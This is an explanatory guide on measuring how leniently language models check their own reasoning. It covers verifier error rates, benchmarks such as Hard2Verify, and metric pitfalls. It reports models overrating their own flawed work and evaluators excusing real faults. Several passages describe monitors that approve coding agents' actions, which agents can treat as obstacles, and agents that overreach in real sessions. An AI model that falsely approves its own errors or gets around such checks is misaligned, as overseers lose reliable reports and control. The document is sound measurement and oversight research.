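# How to Measure and Correct Leniency When Language Models Check Their Own Reasoning

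## What a self-check is and when it becomes a rubber stamp

In a self-check, or self-verification, a language model assesses whether its own reasoning, code or action is correct. The model acts first as the *generator*, which writes the solution or proposes the action, and then as the *verifier*, which gives a verdict, usually "correct" or "incorrect" but sometimes a score. It can do both in a single reply, in successive turns of one conversation, or in separate sessions with no shared history. Developers use self-checks to filter answers, to decide whether an agent (a model that acts through software tools) may run a command, and to grade material for training.

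Self-checks are appealing because checking an answer often takes less work than producing one. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an equation, which may take several steps to solve but only one substitution to test. The paper studies questions about medical images, where this advantage can disappear because testing an answer means reading the same scan again. The check is then a second attempt at the same problem, with a plausible answer already in view.

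A verifier that accepts wrong work about as readily as right work is a rubber stamp: its approval carries no information.

### A worked example

A library buys 6 boxes of 24 books at 5 dollars a book, gets 40 dollars off the order, and splits the bill equally among 4 branches. How much does each branch pay? A model answers in four *reasoning steps*, each small enough to be right or wrong on its own:

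1. 6 × 24 = 144 books.
2. 144 × 5 = 740 dollars.
3. 740 − 40 = 700 dollars.
4. 700 ÷ 4 = 175 dollars per branch.

Step 2 is wrong. The books cost 720 dollars, and each branch owes 170. Steps 3 and 4 use the wrong total, but their own arithmetic is right, so they count as correct here. A stricter labelling scheme would mark every step after the first error as wrong, which would change every score below.

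A verifier that judges only the final answer checks whether 175 is right, not whether each step is, so it misses errors that cancel. If step 3 had read 740 − 40 = 680, the solution would have reached the right answer, 170, through two wrong steps. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) gives this as a reason not to train mathematical models on final answers alone. Many proofs also have no final number to compare.

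Choosing between two answers is another task, because ranking one answer above the other doesn't establish that it is right. A *judge*, meaning a model that compares or scores answers, may sensibly prefer 175 to 190 even if 175 is wrong.

Now suppose the same model reviews its solution. It writes that step 1 multiplies the boxes by the books in each and gets 144, which is correct; that step 2 multiplies the 144 books by the price and gets 740, which is correct; and so on to the end. The review looks diligent, since it covers every step and names every operation. But it copies the figure 740 without redoing the multiplication. The four possible outcomes of a check come out like this:

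| | Verifier accepts | Verifier rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Step is correct | True acceptance: steps 1, 3 and 4 | False alarm: none |
| Step is wrong | False acceptance: step 2 | True rejection: none |

Two rates summarise such a table. The *true-positive rate* (TPR) is the share of correct steps that the verifier accepts, here three out of three. The *true-negative rate* (TNR) is the share of wrong steps that it rejects, here none out of one. The false-acceptance rate is 1 minus the TNR, and the false-alarm rate is 1 minus the TPR.

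Accuracy alone doesn't reveal this failure. Over a hundred solutions like this one, with 300 correct steps and 100 wrong ones in total, a verifier that accepts every step is right 75% of the time and still scores 0.86 on F1, a popular summary measure. A verifier that rejects every step is equally useless, even though its TNR is perfect.

The rubber stamp has an exact definition in these terms. It accepts wrong steps at the same rate as correct ones, so TPR equals 1 − TNR, and *balanced accuracy*, the average of TPR and TNR, is 50%. Write e for the *base rate of errors*, the share of steps that are wrong before any check. The share of accepted steps that are correct is then

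(1 − e) × TPR ÷ [(1 − e) × TPR + e × (1 − TNR)].

For a rubber stamp, the share of correct steps among the accepted ones is 1 − e, the same as without the check. With an error rate e of 25% and a TPR of 90%, a TNR of 80% raises that share from 75% to 93%, while a TNR of 29% raises it only to 79%.

Jin and colleagues measured that last TNR by having six open-weight vision-language models (models that read images as well as text) check their own answers to medical questions. Averaged over five datasets, the models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers.

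### Four effects that are easy to confuse

A verifier can pass the 740 for several reasons, and a repair for one of them may do nothing for another.

*General leniency* is a readiness to accept wrong answers regardless of who wrote them. A high false-acceptance rate on errors from many different sources would show it. The 71.0% above is not enough by itself, because those models checked only their own work. Leniency can also vary with the answer being checked. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) found that a model had a strong bias towards "yes" when assessing its own answers, but the bias disappeared when the answer it was shown was clearly wrong. Given wrong answers it had not written, the model changed the answer in 75% of trials with hard cases, 93% with easy ones and 99% with answers unrelated to the question. These results suggest that 740 is a dangerous error because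 it is close to 720.

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) defines *self-preference* as a model rating its own text above that of other models or humans when human annotators consider the texts equally good. A judge would show self-preference if it kept picking its own text from such equal pairs, whichever text came first. It becomes *harmful self-preference* when the model's own answer is objectively worse, as when a judge picks its own answer of 175 over another model's 170.

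The *own-error effect* is a verifier's tendency to accept its own wrong answers more often than other models' wrong answers to comparable questions. Jin and colleagues found it in all six of their models, with authorship hidden. After adjusting for how permissive each verifier was and how convincing each generator's errors were, the odds that a verifier accepted an error were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when the error was its own. A model that multiplied wrongly once may well do so again when it checks, which could explain the effect without any preference for its own work.

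*Self-attribution bias* comes from how the conversation presents a text rather than from the text's content. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) hold the text fixed and change only how the prompt presents it. The bias appears when a model rates the same line, 144 × 5 = 740, higher as its own earlier output than as text a user pasted in. Telling the model that it wrote the line does not by itself produce the effect.

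### History: 2023 and 2024

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the idea that models may favour their own answers. It called this "self-enhancement bias", a term borrowed from research on social cognition. The researchers compared model judges' verdicts with people's. GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate 10% higher than humans did, and Claude-v1 gave its own a win rate 25% higher. But both judges also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. The researchers concluded that they had too little data to establish the bias.

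In their small test on mathematics, GPT-4 compared two weaker models' answers to ten questions, seeing each pair in both orders. It passed a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials. Asking it to reason step by step cut the failures to 6, and supplying a reference solution cut them to 3. GPT-4 could solve one elementary problem when asked separately, but made a mistake when shown the wrong answers. None of the answers were GPT-4's own, so this was general leniency rather than a preference for its own work.

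In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether models improve their answers when they review them without outside help and answer again. On a sample of 200 questions from GSM8K, a set of school word problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of review and 89.0% after two. Earlier papers had reported gains from the same kind of loop, but Huang and colleagues traced those gains to using the true answers to decide when to stop. GPT-3.5's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 75.9% to 84.3% when the true answers were used this way, and fell to 74.7% when they were not.

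GPT-3.5 also rejected right answers. It kept its first answer to about three quarters of the GSM8K questions, but when it changed an answer, it more often made a right answer wrong than corrected a wrong one. On CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test, one round of review lowered its accuracy from 75.8% to 38.1%. A self-check can therefore fail as badly through false alarms as through false acceptances, and an instruction to look harder for mistakes may only replace false acceptances with false alarms.

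In 2024, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues surveyed research on self-correction in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* and found that the bottleneck was feedback, since models could not reliably produce sound critiques of their own work. They found no convincing case of self-correction through prompting alone on general tasks. Self-correction worked when models had reliable outside feedback, such as the result of running code, and when they had been fine-tuned on large amounts of data. It also worked on a few unusually suitable tasks, such as those where the answer splits into parts that a model can check separately.

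Later work supports the point about training. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that even small models check their own solutions much more accurately after training on that task, and that the skill carries over to other models' solutions. Without such training, results vary. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026), self-verification separated right answers from wrong ones substantially better than a likelihood-based baseline for several models, especially Qwen-7B. On TruthfulQA, whose questions tend to elicit fluent but false answers, the benefit varied between models and, for some models, with the wording of the prompt. So the 2023 title overstates the case if read as a general law about language models, but an untested self-check still can't be assumed to work.

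### Where models check their own work in 2026

Coding agents are the most visible case. GitHub's Copilot coding agent works on programming tasks in the background, and GitHub says it reviews its own changes before it opens a pull request, which is a proposal to merge code into a project. GitHub's *Copilot coding agent now automatically validates code security and quality* (2025) describes how the agent also runs conventional tools that scan for known vulnerabilities and leaked passwords. These tools provide the outside feedback that a model lacks when it rereads its own code. Since August 2026, according to GitHub (2026), Copilot's reviewer can also run automatically on pull requests from bots, including Copilot's own agent.

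Some leniency is deliberate. At OpenAI, a model reviews every internal pull request. Its developers chose to let it miss somewhat more errors so that it would raise fewer false alarms, because people bypass a reviewer that raises too many.

Models also grade training data. For DeepSeekMath-V2, Shao and colleagues trained a verifier to score proofs as sound, slightly flawed or broken, and used its scores as the reward for a proof-writing model. In the last two rounds of training, repeated model checks entirely replaced human experts in labelling new proofs to train the verifier. The team reports that these labels agreed well with expert judgement. Still, a false acceptance matters more here than in ordinary use, because it becomes a wrong label that the next version of the verifier learns from.

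The same project had the library bill problem. When the generator wrote a proof and assessed it in one reply, it tended to rate the proof correct even where the separate verifier easily found flaws. The remedy was to reward the generator for honest self-assessment as well as for good proofs.

An engineering account from Anthropic, published in March 2026, describes similar behaviour in agents that build web applications. When asked to evaluate their own work, the agents praised it confidently even when a human could see that it was mediocre. This happened most in matters of taste, such as page design. Moving the evaluation to a separate agent helped, mainly because its instructions were easier to make strict, but early versions of the evaluator still found real faults, reasoned that they were minor, and approved the work. The account is based on one engineer's experience with Claude Opus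 4.5 and 4.6 rather than a controlled measurement. He also found that with Opus 4.6 the evaluator had become unnecessary for easier tasks.

The most consequential use of self-checks is to approve an agent's own actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that from 14 August an automated check, instead of the user, would by default approve or block the agent's commands on most individual and team plans. An October update extended this to most Claude apps. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar option in OpenAI's Codex. In both systems a separate call, sometimes to a different model, gives the verdict, so neither is a self-check in the narrowest sense. Trębacz and colleagues explain that the check is separate because the main agent is under pressure to finish its task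 and can treat an approval step as one more obstacle.

Codex's reviewer approves about 99% of the requests it sees, which may be right if nearly all of them are harmless. The approval rate alone doesn't show whether the reviewer is a rubber stamp, so it has to be tested on actions known to be dangerous. It denied 90.3% of synthetic cases in which an agent overstepped its instructions.

Human approval can also become a rubber stamp. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. In its study of 1,053 paid testers, each of whom met one planted dangerous command, people stopped 13.6% of the commands and an automated check stopped 89%. The testers were working in a test environment with none of their own code at risk, which may have made them careless, and Anthropic was testing its own product. Still, the gap is wide, and the share of dangerous commands that testers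 stopped fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty prompts.

Planted commands are easier to collect than real ones. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives results for an earlier version of the check on actions from actual use: it blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and let through 17% of the 52 actions in which the agent had really overreached. The company calls the 17% a false-negative rate because it treats "dangerous" as the positive class. With "correct" as the positive class, it is the false-acceptance rate, and the TNR is 83%. Because 17% of 52 is only about nine misses, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from roughly 9% to 30%. The set is small because an action enters it only if an agent attempts something dangerous in a real session and somebody catches and labels it.

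## Collect reasoning steps whose errors are known

Measuring a verifier's TNR requires enough reasoning steps that are already known to be wrong. The same verifier's measured TNR can change by tens of points depending on what counts as a wrong step and where the steps come from.

Three public test sets, all in mathematics, differ in these decisions. For *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), experts marked the first wrong step in solutions that models had written. For *PRMBench* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o inserted errors into correct solutions. In *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), the errors are again ones that models made unprompted, but the models were some of the strongest of the time, and experts labeled every step.

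| | ProcessBench | PRMBench | Hard2Verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the errors | 12 open-weight models | GPT-4o, on request | GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Size | 3,400 solutions | 6,216 solutions, 83,456 steps | 200 solutions, 1,860 steps |
| What has a label | First wrong step | Every step | Every step |
| Who labelled | Experts | GPT-4o; people checked 10% | Experts |
| Steps that build on an error | No label | Mostly correct | Wrong |

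### Natural or injected errors

The easiest way to collect wrong steps is to introduce errors into correct solutions. Song and colleagues took correct solutions from PRM800K, a collection of math solutions with labeled steps, and prompted GPT-4o to rewrite them with a particular kind of flaw, such as a contradiction between two steps or a missing condition. This method can produce as many errors as needed and records where each one is. The resulting solutions have an average of 13.4 steps, of which 2.1 are wrong.

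Injected errors can be too easy to catch. Suppose someone changes the product in step 2 of the library bill from 720 to 740 but leaves step 3 as 720 − 40 = 680. A verifier can reject step 2 without multiplying anything, because it contradicts step 3. Its TNR will be higher than on a solution that carries the 740 through to the end. Rewriting the later steps removes that clue, but the injected error may still be too easy for a self-check. The model under test might never have made that mistake, so it has no particular tendency to repeat it when checking. Injected errors can also be too hard to catch, since a model told to write deceptive errors may produce subtler ones than those that occur naturally.

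Injected errors can expose a very lenient verifier. On PRMBench, ReasonEval-7B, a model trained to score reasoning steps, accepted 95.5% of correct steps but rejected only 21.2% of wrong ones. GPT-4o accepted 82.9% of correct steps and rejected 58.2% of wrong ones.

Some of the steps that PRMBench labels wrong are not false. About a quarter of its items test for redundant or circular reasoning, and a redundant step can be true. A verifier asked only whether a step is correct should accept a true but redundant step, yet this would count as a false acceptance, so measurements of correctness should exclude those items. The labels are also noisy. In the sample that people checked, somewhat over 92% of the modifications were sound. If the rest introduced no real error, even a perfect verifier would score below 100% TNR.

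Natural errors avoid these problems, but someone has to find them. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) uses two sources from research mathematics. Revision notes on preprints, where authors admit that a lemma or theorem was flawed, yielded 100 papers with 109 known errors. A set of referee reports on proofs by AI systems yielded 24 errors in 16 proofs. A revision note that Lemma 5 was wrong doesn't establish that Lemma 4 was right. A set built from such notes can therefore be used to estimate the TNR on the disclosed errors, but not the TPR, because an apparent false alarm may be a real error that nobody has reported.

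Planting errors may be the only option for rare failures, such as an agent's dangerous commands. It then makes sense to report the TNR on planted and natural errors separately, even if there are few natural ones.

### Label steps as well as answers

Final-answer labels are very easy to collect when a program can compare the answer with a key, and they can reveal a checker that approves nearly everything. *Stepwise Think-Critique* (Xu, Lan and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned a small model to criticise its own steps as it wrote them. At that stage of training, the model accepted 98.8% of its right final answers and rejected only 11.4% of its wrong ones, averaged over five mathematics tests.

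Final answers are a poor substitute for step labels because a solution can reach the right answer through wrong steps. In ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues looked at solutions with the right final answer and found at least one wrong step in 3.5% of those to school word problems, 18.8% on the MATH competition set, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH. If the answer key supplied the labels, a perfect step checker would have a TPR of only 48% on Omni-MATH, because it would rightly reject more than half of the solutions labeled correct. The measured TNR would cover only solutions with wrong final answers, so it would leave out errors in solutions that still ended correctly.

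Another shortcut is to have a stronger model label the steps. Xu and colleagues had no human step labels for their test problems, so they used GPT-5-mini. On Hard2Verify, where experts have labelled the steps, Pandit and colleagues measured GPT-5-mini's TNR at 67.3%, which means it would have labelled about 255 of the 780 wrong steps as correct. Its labels were probably better on Xu and colleagues' problems, which were mostly easier. But if the verifier misses the same errors as the labeller, those misses aren't counted and the verifier's measured TNR is too high.

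Human labels also have a selection problem. For ProcessBench, three experts labelled each solution, and Zheng and colleagues added up to two more until three agreed. They discarded the roughly 30% of solutions on which three experts never agreed. Experts disagreed more often about wrong solutions. Among the Omni-MATH solutions that were kept, the first three experts agreed on 47.8% of the wrong ones and 80.1% of the correct ones. Verifiers would probably miss the discarded errors too, so the remaining set probably overstates how well they find errors.

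### Decide what happens after the first mistake

So far, steps 3 and 4 of the library bill have counted as correct. Pandit and colleagues would count them as wrong because they depend on the error in step 2. Their rule comes from competitions, where a proof has to be right throughout to earn full marks.

The choice can turn a good verifier into a bad one. Suppose one verifier checks the arithmetic of each line on its own and rejects only step 2, while another rejects step 2 and everything after it:

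| | Later steps count as correct | Later steps count as wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects step 2 only | TPR 3/3, TNR 1/1 | TPR 1/1, TNR 1/3 |
| Rejects steps 2, 3 and 4 | TPR 1/3, TNR 1/1 | TPR 1/1, TNR 3/3 |

Two verifiers can find the same mistake but label the later steps differently if they follow different rules, so the prompt has to tell the verifier which rule the labels follow, as the Hard2Verify prompt does. The strict rule, which marks every step that builds on a mistake as wrong, also gives early errors extra weight. A mistake in step 2 of a twelve-step proof may produce eleven wrong steps, and a verifier that misses the mistake will probably miss most of them.

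Zheng and colleagues avoided the question in ProcessBench by labelling only the first error. The verifier must identify that step or report that there is no error. The TNR therefore becomes the share of flawed solutions in which the verifier identifies the right step. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness*, distinguish passing the whole flawed solution, which is a false acceptance, from rejecting the wrong step. Only false acceptance is leniency, so 1 minus the TNR overstates the false-acceptance rate on a first-error test, and a builder should count the two failures separately.

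### Choose whose errors to include

A self-check has to catch the errors of the model that runs it, so the test set needs that model's own solutions to the kind of task it will face. Other models' solutions are useful for comparison but cannot replace them. Test sets also become outdated as new models appear. Zhou and colleagues cite evidence that evaluators trained on earlier models' solutions generalise poorly to newer models' solutions.

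The mix of generators matters because stronger models' errors are generally harder to catch. A set full of a weak model's obvious errors will give a high TNR that won't hold for a strong model's errors, so it is safer to report the TNR for each generator than to pool them. A model may also treat its own solutions differently when they are pasted into a new prompt than when it has just produced them in the conversation.

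### Hard2Verify, a model case

Pandit and colleagues collected 80 problems from ten recent mathematics competitions, including the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and the 2024 Putnam. They chose recent problems so that verifiers would be less likely to have seen the solutions in training, though this advantage fades as newer models train on newer text. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each wrote one solution to every problem, without web search or code, and divided it into steps. The researchers removed degenerate outputs and solutions made of a few dense steps, which left 200 solutions with 1,860 steps. Of these solutions, 78.5% are for open-ended problems, such as proofs, so a verifier can't judge them by matching a final answer.

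Fifty-two annotators labelled the steps, and 35 of them had a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field. They could refer to official solutions, and each set of labels went through three rounds of review. Each solution took an average of 90 minutes to grade and another 63 to review, or about 510 hours for all 200 solutions. The annotators found 780 wrong steps, 42% of the total, and only 42 solutions were correct throughout.

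The researchers then tested 29 verifiers. The table shows three versions of the TNR for five of them, all computed on the same 200 solutions. The whole-solution version counts a flawed solution as caught if the verifier rejects any of its steps. For the first-error version, the verifier must identify the first wrong step in answer to a separate prompt.

| Verifier | TPR, steps | TNR, steps | TNR, whole solutions | TNR, first error |
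|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94.4% | 78.7% | 93.7% | 62.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.1% | 78.6% | 90.5% | 52.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.5% | 43.7% | 58.9% | 25.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.2% | 14.1% | 20.3% | 12.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 98.4% | 10.1% | 16.5% | 1.3% |

The first two columns show the main finding, which is that weaker verifiers fail by marking nearly every step correct, so the TNR falls towards 0 as the TPR approaches 100%. The pattern isn't perfect at the bottom of the list, where Qwen2.5-7B accepted 87% of wrong steps but also rejected 16% of correct ones.

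In the table, GPT-5's TNR is 94%, 79% or 63% depending on what it has to reject, so the unit of measurement matters a lot. The whole-solution figure is the easiest to inflate, because a verifier that rejects steps almost at random will reject at least one step in a long solution, and therefore the solution itself. Skywork-PRM-7B rejected 95.9% of flawed solutions in this way, but it rejected only 25.5% of wrong steps and passed 17.7% of correct solutions.

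In two cases that the researchers examined, ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B, one of the lenient verifiers, accepted claims with too little support. In one, Gemini had shown that an equality held at one point and then treated it as holding everywhere. In the other, Claude had split a proof into cases and left one out. Annotators were told to reject unfounded leaps and missing cases, while the verifiers were asked only whether a step was correct and consistent with what came before. That difference may explain some of the false acceptances, but it can't explain most of the variation between verifiers. With the same prompt, GPT-5 rejected 79% of the wrong steps and GPT-4.1 rejected 14%.

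#### The fall from ProcessBench

Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B is a *process reward model*, a model trained to score each step of a solution. In the benchmark's best-known comparison, it scored 78.3 on the first-error task on ProcessBench, the best result at the time, and 37.3 on Hard2Verify. The scores are *balanced F1*, the harmonic mean of TPR and TNR. Llama-3.3-70B fell from 58.0 on ProcessBench to 2.5 on Hard2Verify, where it located the first error in 2 of 158 flawed solutions.

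Hard2Verify has harder problems, stronger generators and a stricter standard of proof than ProcessBench, so the fall can't be attributed to any one of these differences. Its solutions are also longer, and *Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) measured an average of about 2,000 tokens (word fragments) per solution, against 260 to 760 in the parts of ProcessBench. Pandit and colleagues are too harsh in describing 37.3 as well below random guessing, because they define a random guesser as one with a TPR and TNR of 50%, and guessing would not pick the right step out of nine half the time. The fall does show that a high score on older, easier solutions is weak evidence of how well a verifier will do on frontier work.

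#### Recovering the two rates

Many papers publish balanced accuracy and balanced F1 but leave the TPR and TNR to an appendix, or omit them. The two rates can be worked out. Write A for balanced accuracy and F for balanced F1. The rates add up to 2A, and because F is their product divided by A, their product is A × F. Two numbers with a known sum and product are the roots of a quadratic equation:

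A ± √(A × (A − F)).

For GPT-4.1, A is 56.17 and F is 24.66. The square root of 56.17 × 31.51 is 42.07, so the rates are 56.17 ± 42.07, or 98.24% and 14.10%, the same as in the paper's appendix. The formula doesn't show which rate is the TPR and which is the TNR. The larger one is the TPR for a lenient verifier but the TNR for one that rejects nearly everything, so identifying them with certainty requires one more published figure, such as the share of steps accepted.

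The method works only for the harmonic mean of TPR and TNR, which ProcessBench calls "F1". That name usually refers to the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

#### Checking their own solutions

Pandit and colleagues also used the three generators as verifiers, so each model checked its own solutions as well as the others'. Gemini 2.5 Pro had its lowest TNR on its own solutions, but so did GPT-5 on Gemini's. Gemini's errors were hard for both to catch, and the comparison can't separate that difficulty from any leniency in Gemini's checks of its own work. Claude Sonnet 4's errors were the easiest for all three verifiers to catch, and its solutions also had the largest share of wrong steps, so they raise every pooled TNR in the table above.

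GPT-5 and Gemini each accepted their own correct steps more often than the other's. Gemini accepted 92.9% of its own correct steps and 85.1% of GPT-5's.

For each problem, the researchers also compared the share of steps a model got right with the share of its own steps it judged correctly. The second share was generally higher for all three models, with exceptions on a few problems, and the researchers take this as grounds for optimism about verification. This is a weak test, however, because a model that accepts every step judges correctly exactly the steps it got right, which makes the two shares equal. A higher second share shows that checking has some value, but the model may still miss most of its errors.

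### Results from 2026

In August 2026, Wang and colleagues published Hard2Verify results for newer models. They treat "wrong" as the positive class, so their recall is the TNR. The TPR can be calculated as twice the balanced accuracy minus the TNR.

| Verifier | TPR | TNR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 85.0% | 82.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.9% | 62.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.3% | 56.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 93.6% | 51.6% |
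| gpt-oss-120b | 93.5% | 50.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 97.9% | 34.7% |

The old pattern is still there, in a milder form. Wang and colleagues used a different prompt, so Gemini's TNR of 57% in this table, compared with 79% in the earlier one, doesn't show a decline. Their prompt asks for a list of specific, well-evidenced defects, and any step that the verifier doesn't mention counts as accepted. The scores of gpt-oss-120b, the one model in both studies, suggest how much this matters. Its TNR was 61.7% in the 2025 study and between 50.3% and 55.3% in four runs here. With the original prompt, GPT-5.4 reached a balanced F1 of 85.3, almost the same as GPT-5's 85.8 the year before.

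Results on finished proofs may not carry over to raw reasoning. Wang and colleagues also tested GPT-5.4 on DeltaBench, a set of long chains of thought from reasoning models, where its TPR was 61.1% and its TNR was 62.5%. Part of the drop may come from the labels, since DeltaBench counts both false and unhelpful sections as wrong.

Barkallah and colleagues ran the smaller GPT-5.4 mini eight times on each Hard2Verify solution and counted a step as rejected if any run rejected it. This caught around 90% of the wrong steps, though every extra run adds false alarms. The same procedure still missed roughly 40% of the known errors in the research papers.

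### How many wrong steps are enough

The precision of a TNR depends on the number of wrong steps, n, and not on the size of the whole set. If the steps are independent, the 95% margin is roughly

1.96 × √(TNR × (1 − TNR) ÷ n).

With 80 wrong steps and a TNR of 25%, the margin is 9.5 points, so the true value could plausibly be between 15% and 35%. Narrowing the margin to 5 points takes about 290 wrong steps. At a TNR of 50%, where the margin is widest, it takes about 385, which is the number to plan for when nobody knows the TNR in advance. If a quarter of all steps are wrong, finding 290 wrong ones means labelling about 1,160 steps.

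The formula is unreliable near 0% and 100%. For Llama-3.3-70B's 2 successes in 158, it gives a range that starts below zero. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative, gives 0.3% to 4.5%.

The bigger problem is that steps in the same solution are not independent. A verifier that misses a false lemma will tend to pass everything built on it, so five wrong steps may provide little more information than one. To account for this, Wang and colleagues resampled whole solutions instead of single steps. They drew a new set of solutions at random from the original ones, allowing repeats, and recomputed the score. They did this 10,000 times to see how much the score varied.

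For Claude Opus 4.6, treating all the steps as independent would give a margin of about 2.4 points on balanced F1, while resampling whole solutions gave 3.7. For MiniMax-M3, a more lenient verifier, the margins are 3.6 and 6.8. Because the intervals are 1.5 to 1.9 times as wide, a builder needs between two and four times as many wrong steps for the same precision. The 290 wrong steps above become roughly 650 to 1,050, so even Hard2Verify, with 780, can measure a TNR of 25% only to within about 5 or 6 points. Since several solutions often answer the same problem, resampling whole problems would be safer still.

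Results also vary between repeated runs. Wang and colleagues tested Qwen3.6-27B four times on the same 780 wrong steps with the same prompt, and its TNR ranged from 33.5% to 44.5%.

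## Score correct and wrong steps separately

Whether labelled steps reveal a lenient verifier depends on the score used. Suppose a model writes 1,000 steps, 80 of them wrong, and the verifier has a TPR of 95% and a TNR of 25%. It accepts 874 of the 920 correct steps and 60 of the 80 wrong ones. The table compares this verifier with one that accepts everything, one that rejects everything, and a good one with the same TPR but a TNR of 90%.

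| | Lenient | Accepts everything | Rejects everything | Good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct steps accepted, of 920 | 874 | 920 | 0 | 874 |
| Wrong steps accepted, of 80 | 60 | 80 | 0 | 8 |
| Accuracy | 89.4% | 92.0% | 8.0% | 94.6% |
| F1 | 94.3% | 95.8% | 0% | 97.0% |
| Balanced accuracy | 60.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 92.5% |

### Why accuracy and F1 hide leniency

The lenient verifier's accuracy is 89.4%, lower than the 92% it would get by accepting every step. It catches 20 wrong steps but also rejects 46 correct ones. At the same TPR, it would need a TNR of 57.5% to reach 92% accuracy.

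Wrong steps barely count here because they are rare. In terms of the base rate e, accuracy equals

(1 − e) × TPR + e × TNR.

When e is 8%, one point of TPR raises accuracy as much as 11.5 points of TNR. A developer who tunes a prompt for accuracy will therefore give up ten points of TNR to gain one point of TPR, and end up with a more lenient verifier.

F1 is the harmonic mean of *precision*, the share of accepted steps that are correct, and *recall*, which is another name for the TPR. In terms of counts, it is

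2 × true acceptances ÷ (2 × true acceptances + false acceptances + false alarms).

This formula leaves out the wrong steps that the verifier rejects. The good verifier rejects 72 of them and the lenient one rejects 20, yet their F1 scores are less than three points apart. A verifier that accepts every step would score between the two.

Accuracy and F1 also depend on the share of steps that are wrong. If 400 of the 1,000 steps were wrong, the same lenient verifier would have an accuracy of 67% and an F1 of 77.6%, while accepting every step would give 60% and 75%. That reverses the ranking. The lenient verifier has the higher accuracy when more than a sixth of the steps are wrong, and the higher F1 when more than a fifth are.

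### Balanced accuracy and its limits

Balanced accuracy is 60% for the lenient verifier and 50% for the rubber stamp, at any base rate. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend it for choosing between verifiers. Their argument starts from *Youden's J*, a statistic from medical testing that equals TPR + TNR − 1. J is 0 for a rubber stamp and 1 for a perfect verifier, and balanced accuracy rescales it to (J + 1) ÷ 2.

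When a verifier estimates the error rates of two models, the difference it finds is, on average, J times the true difference. The lenient verifier has a J of 0.20. If one model gets 8% of its steps wrong and another 18%, the verifier will reject 6.6% of the first model's steps and 8.6% of the second's, so a difference of ten points shrinks to two.

Collot and colleagues report a real case in which two verifiers tried to detect a class that made up 83 of 1,000 responses. The first caught 63 of the 83 and raised 133 false alarms, while the second caught 47 and raised 69. The second verifier scores higher on both accuracy and F1. F1 already treats the rare class as positive here, so swapping the classes doesn't fix it. The first verifier scores higher on balanced accuracy, 81% to 75%. Collot and colleagues call the first verifier the correct choice, and for comparing models it is. But a team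 that has to investigate every alarm by hand might reasonably miss 16 more cases to avoid 64 false alarms.

They also simulated 100,000 choices among three verifiers. Choosing by balanced accuracy found the best verifier for ranking five models in 75.2% of cases, compared with 67.5% for accuracy and 61.7% for F1. The advantage may differ in size for real verifiers. The simulation drew both rates uniformly at random, so about half of the simulated verifiers were worse than guessing.

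Balanced accuracy can also mislead, because it doesn't show which kind of error a verifier makes. A verifier with a TPR of 25% and a TNR of 95% also scores 60%, though it would reject three quarters of the correct work. The two kinds of error can also do different amounts of damage. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors in training, describes an experiment in which models learned to write code from deliberately corrupted test results. At the same J of 0.3, a model trained with mostly false alarms scored 16.0 and one trained with mostly false acceptances scored 14.6, against 20.8 without corruption. Collot and colleagues themselves advise looking at both rates as well as the summary score.

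Balanced accuracy can still vary in practice, even though its formula leaves out the base rate of errors. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier whose TNR fell from 68% to 17% as the generator got stronger. A stronger generator also makes fewer errors, so the base rate and the TNR tend to fall together.

### One verifier, several F1 scores

Published scores are hard to compare because papers disagree about which class is positive. For the lenient verifier, the choice changes nearly every number:

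| Published name | "Correct" is positive | "Wrong" is positive |
|---|---|---|
| Recall or sensitivity | 95% | 25% |
| Specificity | 25% | 95% |
| False-positive rate | 75% | 5% |
| False-negative rate | 5% | 75% |
| Precision | 93.6% | 30.3% |
| F1 | 94.3% | 27.4% |

A verifier can therefore have a false-positive rate of 5% and still accept three quarters of all errors. Accuracy and balanced accuracy are the same in both columns.

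ProcessBench (Zheng et al.) uses "F1" to mean balanced F1, the harmonic mean of TPR and TNR. Calculated from step verdicts, the lenient verifier's balanced F1 is 39.6%. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two rates, so leniency reduces it more than it reduces balanced accuracy, and a verifier that accepts everything scores 0. *Macro-F1*, the average of the two F1 scores in the table, is 60.8%. The same 1,000 verdicts can therefore give an "F1" of 94.3%, 60.8%, 39.6% or 27.4%, depending on the definition.

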